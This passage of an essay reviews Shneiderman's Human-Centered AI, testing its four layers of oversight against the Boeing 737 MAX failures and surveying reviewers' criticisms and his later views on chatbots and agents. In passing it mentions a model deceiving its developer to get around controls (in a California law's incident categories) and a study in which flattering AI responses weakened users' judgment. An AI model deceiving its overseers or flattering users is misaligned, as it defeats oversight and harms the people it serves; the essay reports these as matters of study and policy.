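Records also can't prevent accidents unless someone has the power to stop the machine. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but the 737 MAX kept flying, and a second crash killed 157 more people.

### The four layers

Shneiderman's answer is to surround AI systems with several layers of oversight. In October 2020, Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, listed 15 recommendations in three groups of five, for teams, organizations and industries. Government regulation was number 11, grouped with auditors and insurers. The book makes it a separate fourth layer, as the publisher's abstract of chapter 18, *Introduction* (2022), explains. The recommendations fit the book's layers like this:

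| Layer | Aim | Recommendations from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering teams | Reliable systems | 1. Audit trails; 2. Software engineering workflows; 3. Verification and validation testing; 4. Bias testing; 5. Explainable user interfaces |
| Managers | Safety culture | 6. Leadership commitment; 7. Hiring and training for safety; 8. Reporting of failures and near misses; 9. Internal review boards; 10. Alignment with industry standards |
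| Outside bodies | Trustworthy certification | 12. External audits by accounting firms; 13. Insurance; 14. Civil society organizations; 15. Professional organizations and research institutes |
| Government | Fair business practices and public safety | 11. Government intervention and regulation |

Bias testing checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Killoran and Park mention tests for race, gender and accessibility. An explainable interface shows users how the system reached a decision, so that they can challenge it. Engineers do the testing and build the interfaces, but managers must be willing to pay for the time this takes, which is one reason Shneiderman cares about safety culture.

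Outside bodies then check the managers. An insurer that has to pay for AI failures can refuse to cover a developer until it meets certain conditions, much as insurers have long pushed builders to follow fire and safety codes. This should work well for common accidents but less well for new kinds of disaster, because insurers rely on past claims to set prices.

Giving government its own layer was an improvement because government can ground every aircraft of one type. An auditor can write a critical report and an insurer can withhold cover, but neither has that power.

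### Would the layers have stopped MCAS?

The 737 MAX had all four layers in some form. Engineers tested the software, Boeing had safety managers, and some of its employees, called authorized representatives, checked the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then certified the aircraft. In the 2020 draft, Shneiderman names the FAA among the bodies whose oversight can make technology trustworthy, a few pages before he discusses MCAS.

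The representatives were the weak point, because Boeing paid them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which they failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all of these broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure". Four representatives knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The agency's managers also sometimes overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

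Commercial pressure also affected the layers inside Boeing. The company was racing to compete with Airbus, and managers on the 737 MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. In 2018 a senior plant supervisor urged a pause in production, citing military practice, and his general manager allegedly replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

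Several layers protect people better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one flaw in 10,000 gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same pressure causes all four to miss the same flaws, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

Shneiderman names the overseers in his recommendations but doesn't say what would make them independent. Elsewhere, he has treated close relationships between audit firms and their clients' audit committees as an advantage because they make clients more likely to act on the firms' advice. The 737 MAX shows the danger of that closeness. A four-layer model needs rules about who pays the overseers, who can fire them, and whether they must report a danger to someone outside the company.

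Still, parts of aviation's system worked. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which did so on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. American and French investigators could publicly dispute the Ethiopian report because they did not answer to the investigators who wrote it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA controlled the people who made these checks, which support Shneiderman's general idea better than the certification process does.

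### Measuring trust and paying for it

The book also proposes a scale for measuring how trustworthy a system is. Killoran and Park welcome the attempt but doubt the scale is useful, because it relies on many subjective items, such as "fairness was tested". They fear that developers could use it to superficially justify systems they had not tested properly in the field.

This worry is well founded. The example statement, "Fairness was tested", also omits how the system did on the test. A company could find serious bias, release the product anyway and still truthfully agree with the statement. Boeing could likewise have said in 2012 that a pilot had tested an MCAS failure in a simulator. A better item would include the groups compared, the largest acceptable difference in error rates, and the result.

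Killoran and Park also object that trustworthiness, dignity and justice are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared in a common unit. That is a good argument against combining them into one score, but not against reporting a separate result for each. Killoran and Park would prefer incentives for testing before release and for meaningful human control. But whoever gives out the rewards must be able to tell a good test from a token one, so much of the measurement problem remains.

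Taylor raises a more practical difficulty. Human-centered design requires software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and these very different groups need time to plan and build relationships. Not every organization has such people, she notes, and time can be scarce in the private sector. A small firm could hardly adopt all 15 recommendations at once, and the 2020 list includes no guidance on which to drop.

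Shneiderman's February 2020 draft suggests a way to choose, by separating low-stakes systems, such as film recommendations, from consequential ones in fields like medicine and finance, and from life-critical ones such as pacemakers and aircraft. A pacemaker maker would then need the external audit that a film recommendation firm could reasonably skip. But resources alone would not have been enough, since Boeing had the staff and the money.

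### Oversight of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

California has since adopted a form of incident reporting for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This resembles Shneiderman's eighth recommendation but is narrower. Three of the law's four categories of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers would therefore often not have to report an AI near miss comparable to the Lion Air crew's safe landing in Jakarta.

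Some AI companies have also given outside assessors internal access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The groups publish independently, but OpenAI agrees on the scope of the work with them and may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

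These assessors have a clear advantage over Boeing's authorized representatives because they don't work for the company they assess, but they are there at the companies' invitation. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX without Boeing's consent, whereas an assessor who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model can only warn the company and, within the agreed limits, the public.

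## How did reviewers judge the book, and how has Shneiderman argued its case since?

Most reviewers agreed with Shneiderman that people should stay in charge of AI. They disagreed about how well he had made the case, and about who would really be in charge if designers followed his advice.

### The reviews

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's reviewer found little to dispute in the book. The reviewer welcomed Shneiderman as a "kindred spirit" in computer science, but pointed out that human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had been making many of his points for 40 years. The reviewer wanted the book to include more of their recent work, found it longer than necessary, and thought that some of the later material, such as accident investigation, had little to do with AI. The reviewer called these criticisms minor, but the shortage of recent research seems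 more serious, because human factors researchers study a question Shneiderman left open in his 2020 draft: how people can keep their skills and stay alert when a machine does most of the work.

Ron Baecker, another veteran of human-computer interaction, praises the book's governance proposals in *Human-Centered AI — an important new book by Ben Shneiderman* (2022). He worries that with self-driving cars, care for older people and autonomous weapons, there may be too little time for human control, or people may decide that there is too little. These are different problems. When a car is about to hit something, its driver has no time to intervene, whatever the designer would like. But a supervisor has plenty of time to oversee a robot that helps someone get dressed, and if nobody does, the likely reason is cost, which a better interface won't fix.

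Reviewers interested in policy and ethics were also mostly positive. Taylor disagreed with the book about robots as partners, and wanted more advice on ways to involve users in design beyond interviewing them. She suggested storyboards and design fiction, which uses invented stories to explore possible products. Killoran and Park doubted the book's scale for measuring trust, but wrote that business ethicists rarely see values and sound technical design brought together so well.

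Brian Clegg (2022), writing for general readers on a popular science review blog, gave the book four stars and called it one of the most important AI books of recent years, but he thought its useful content would fit into a couple of magazine articles. He was frustrated that an expert on user interfaces had written a book with such a bad interface, full of introductions and summaries that repeat the same points. Grossman was more interested in power. She thought people worried less about robots taking their jobs than about machines deciding on their benefits, mortgages and pay, and she praised Shneiderman for discussing how to put pressure on the companies that own AI systems.

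The reviewers disagree about the writing. Baecker finds the book "very readable" and the human factors reviewer praises its "great examples", while the reviewer for The New Atlantis complains of jargon and too few concrete examples. Repetition may explain part of the disagreement, since Clegg noticed that the book keeps returning to the smartphone camera in almost the same words.

Oxford University Press's page for the book prints extracts from reviews alongside endorsements, which differ from reviews as evidence because publishers collect them to sell books. Among the endorsers, Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, calls the book a "tour de force", and Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, calls it "truly trailblazing". Alan Mackworth, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, predicts controversy and urges AI scientists to engage with the book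 even if they contest it.

Few AI researchers seem to have assessed the book in a published review. Taylor, a roboticist, comes closest. This gap matters because Shneiderman was criticizing how AI researchers think and wanted to change it.

The extracts from reviews can also mislead. The publisher quotes Andrada on the accessible style but leaves out all three of her objections. It also quotes Marc Steen, who reviewed the book for the journal Prometheus, as saying that it "does a great job in promoting HCAI". This praise is a poor guide to Steen's overall verdict.

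### Control over machines and control over people

The most hostile review, in The New Atlantis, begins with Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Babbage saw that mechanizing mental work would speed up calculation and also help managers, who could divide a job into steps, improve each one, and pay less for those that needed less skill. The reviewer concludes that "machine intelligence" has always meant both the clever behavior of the machine and the information it gives managers about their workers.

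On this view, Shneiderman wants to bring machines under control but gives too little thought to how people use machines to control one another. The reviewer's best example is cars. Shneiderman suggests in the book that drivers may eventually need less control as regional centers take on more supervision, and that police, fire and ambulance crews might control nearby cars in an emergency. Such powers could save lives, but a driver whose car the police can steer has less control than the driver of an ordinary car. Similarly, the extra control in Shneiderman's best pain-relief design went to hospital staff rather than patients.

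The reviewer also attacks a passage in which Shneiderman writes that some people see China's camera network and Social Credit System as invasive, but that these systems give the country "huge databases that enable rapid progress" in machine learning. The objection reveals a gap in the two-dimensional framework, whose vertical axis measures users' control. The people a camera watches are not its users, so a police force with full control of a highly automated surveillance network would belong in the top right corner, where Shneiderman wants most designs to be. He would presumably object on human rights grounds, but the framework gives him no basis for doing so.

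The reviewer is less convincing about governance, dismissing Shneiderman's four layers of oversight as ever more bureaucracy. The 737 MAX needed overseers who were more independent of Boeing, and the reviewer proposes no other way to get them. But the reviewer is right to ask what the "bias testing leader" whom Shneiderman wants each development team to appoint will count as fair. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from every group, or it could set the same maximum risk of default for everyone. If the groups' credit histories differ, it usually can't do both, and someone has to decide which is fair because that can't be settled by testing.

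### Andrada's objections

In the philosophy of science journal Metascience, Andrada recommends the book but doubts that doing more with a machine always extends a person's abilities. She says people sometimes hand the ability over to the machine instead, and cites growing evidence that GPS devices can harm people's sense of direction.

Shneiderman's definition of HCAI makes this loss easy to miss, because he asks for products that enhance human performance, and a driver with GPS does perform better. The loss appears only when the device fails. Andrada agrees with him that good interfaces help people stay in control. Shneiderman could build her concern into his method by having designers also test people without the tool after they have used it for months, and compare them with people who never had it.

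Her complaint about the environment is harder to answer. Andrada finds nothing in the book on AI's ecological footprint, and almost nothing on hardware beyond the brief, hopeful reply about extractive industry. Giving users more control does not address this problem. Two chatbots with identical controls would occupy the same point on Shneiderman's chart even if one used ten times as much electricity. A book on interface design could reasonably leave out AI's electricity use if it did not also offer AI as a way to protect the environment.

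Andrada also questions whether there is a universal "human" to put at the center. She grants that Shneiderman mentions cultural differences in several places, but thinks he assumes that everyone values autonomy and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to get things done), when some cultures may care as much or more about sustainability and other forms of life. Shneiderman comes close to this point in a passage on bias, quoted in The New Atlantis, which says that Indigenous communities often emphasize environment, kinship and community. But this changes little, because his framework is still based on how much control the user has.

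Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, takes this line of criticism further by drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought "the human" was a fairly recent idea that might not last. Ryan fears that if people enhanced by AI become the model of a human being, others will place less value on people who cannot or will not use it. He calls Shneiderman the most influential HCAI scholar and quotes him alongside writers who want a symbiosis of people and machines. This is a little unfair, because Shneiderman insists on keeping the two apart. But the pressure Ryan describes does not require any merging. For example, an accountant who refuses to use a supertool may struggle to find work even if nobody thinks she should merge with the software.

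### After publication

Shneiderman has continued to make his case in notes to a mailing list, which he started in March 2021 with a few dozen colleagues. HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) reprints his retrospective on the first hundred notes, by which time the list had more than 3,000 subscribers. He admits there that the good reviews eventually eased his fear that the next one would be an attack. He also calls HCAI "still a minority position". In February 2022 he posted a Wikipedia article about HCAI, which an administrator removed as "not really notable yet".

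Shneiderman cites the rise in Google Scholar citations for HCAI, from 12 in 2017 to 1,524 in 2022, as evidence of progress. These figures probably reflect the popularity of the phrase more than agreement with him. In February 2023, Ryan searched another database for papers on human-centered AI and found 334. He excluded 149 that were not explicitly about it and another 114 that contained little about its values or content.

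Writing the notes changed Shneiderman's mind about one of the book's three goals. He came to think that seeking safer systems was more realistic than promising fully safe ones. The notes also led to *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, his 2022 perspective for the US National Academy of Engineering. In it, he breaks a job into subtasks and asks which ones AI can do reliably and which ones people want to control. Such a list is more useful than a single point on a chart because it shows who decides what.

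In another exchange, reprinted by HCI International, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defended the idea of AI as a teammate. She agreed with Shneiderman that the AI of the time had failed to deliver "any 'teammate' like qualities", but asked whether future systems might, and whether people would want them to. Shneiderman replied with his usual argument that tools make better use of computers' distinctive strengths.

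### Chatbots with control panels

By 2023 Shneiderman considered ChatGPT an impressive supertool, but he wanted stronger protections against fabrications and abusive language. He sided with those who wanted to pause its spread while development continued. In the abstract of his November 2025 Princeton talk, he recommended expert reviews and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

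Shneiderman was still worried in March 2026, when he gave a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information. His abstract again calls generative AI "alarmingly flawed" (CHIIR, 2026). According to his summary of the talk in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), he argued against the belief that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, will meet people's needs for information through conversation.

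Shneiderman's alternative starts with an ordinary written request but adds a control panel. Someone looking for a restaurant or a flight would see buttons, menus and sliders, and could easily change a choice and see the result. He proposed a similar panel for ChatGPT that would display goals, styles, tones and formats. By his count, ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so never ask for. Displaying them would help because people recognize options more easily than they recall them.

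This is a sensible idea, and designers could test it without waiting for better AI. Shneiderman also predicts that such interfaces would lead more people to take on ambitious tasks and turn experts into "SuperExperts", but he offers no trial to support this. Chirag Shah, a researcher he had corresponded with before the conference, suggested a design competition to find a search interface that is useful and "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window".

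In the same note, Shneiderman reports a study in Science that is awkward for his proposal. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI responses made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or repair relationships. Shneiderman was particularly interested in this loss of responsibility. People also rated the flattering responses as higher in quality and trusted those models more. A control panel that lets users choose the tone would give them more control over the chatbot, but many may choose the flattering tone that harms their judgment.

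### The argument with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman's objections to agents go back to his debates with Pattie Maes. Maes, Shneiderman and Jim Miller of Apple promised a "hotly contested" argument in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), the abstract for one of these debates. Maes hoped agents would spare people from information overload, while Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his point-and-drag style of interface. A blog post, *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents*, quotes his 1997 claim that this style can make interfaces "comprehensible, predictable and controllable". He used the same three adjectives in the CHIIR abstract 29 years later.

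UIST, a conference on user interface technology, scheduled a new debate between Shneiderman and Maes for November 4, 2026. Its programme, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), calls their earlier debate a draw. Direct manipulation survived in touchscreens and dashboards, while Maes's agents came into use under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots. Shneiderman's own proposal for search supports this reading, because he would use AI to set the defaults on his control panels, adjust them to the context and recommend options, which is some of what Maes wanted agents to do.

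Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent" because he thinks it raises computers to the level of people. In his March 2026 note, he quotes his message to Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed about what computers are but thought the phrase understated their effects: "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know". Shah's point is persuasive, because someone can correctly believe that a chatbot has no intentions and still come away with false beliefs or less desire to learn.

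The control panel also suits some tasks better than others. A hotel website can list its options because its designers know nearly everything a guest might ask for. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and nobody can list in advance every choice that will come up in such a job. Suppose an agent finds, while repairing a company's billing software, that the simplest repair would erase old invoices. A slider the user set earlier is no help with that choice, so the agent needs to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible.

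Shneiderman had discussed Ryen White's optimistic article about search agents. After the keynote, White raised these long-running tasks and asked how to keep people at the center. Shneiderman's book offers more help with this than his keynote does. A control center would let someone supervise several agents at once, and an audit trail would show what the agents had done, but the supervisor would still have to stay alert all day.

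### Is all AI human-centered?

Guest (2026), a cognitive scientist, attacks the label itself in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artifact seems to take over some human mental work, however little. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the people who woke workers by knocking on their windows. Since all AI in this sense involves human cognition, Guest argues that human-centered AI "cannot be any other way".

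Guest then divides these relationships by their effects. Replacement is neutral, enhancement is beneficial, and displacement is harmful because it makes people lose skills and hides other people's work. The same device can fall into different groups. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but may stop a child from learning how.

Guest's 2025 preprint cites Shneiderman's book only once, in a long list of works for comparison, and doesn't discuss it. Its argument doesn't show that his label is empty, because AI can involve people without serving them, as a sweatshop does. Shneiderman uses "human-centered" for a design goal that some products meet and others don't. Guest's contrast between enhancement and displacement is close to Shneiderman's between empowering people and replacing them, and the two also agree about cameras.

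Guest and Shneiderman disagree about chatbots. Guest compares language models with essay writing and chatbots with companionship, and classes both as displacement, whereas Shneiderman sees ChatGPT as a flawed supertool. Guest's verdict is too sweeping by the standard of the calculator example. A student who submits a chatbot's essay avoids learning to write, but a novelist who asks it to find inconsistencies in a finished draft has already done the writing. Guest has a stronger argument about the low-paid workers who label data and refine chatbots' answers. Shneiderman's framework measures the user's control and leaves out these workers.

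Other writers have used the book as a template. STS Roundtable's *HCAI STS.The Concept*, a set of slides on organizational design, reproduces the book's two-dimensional framework and governance structures, and cites a December 2025 model for judging how far an organization has adopted HCAI. The slides show that the ideas are easy to teach and apply, but do not test them.

Researchers in Shneiderman's field are meanwhile wondering how much of their work to hand to AI. In *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, written for a panel at a major conference in April 2026, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if generative AI took over much of what people used to do by "hand and head". The paper describes a prediction that designers will need far less direct involvement from people, because language models can instantly produce imaginary users, surveys and transcripts. Shneiderman's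 definition of HCAI requires designers to watch real people using a product. A team that tested only on simulated users could still build something helpful, but it would not find out when real users behaved in ways it hadn't expected.
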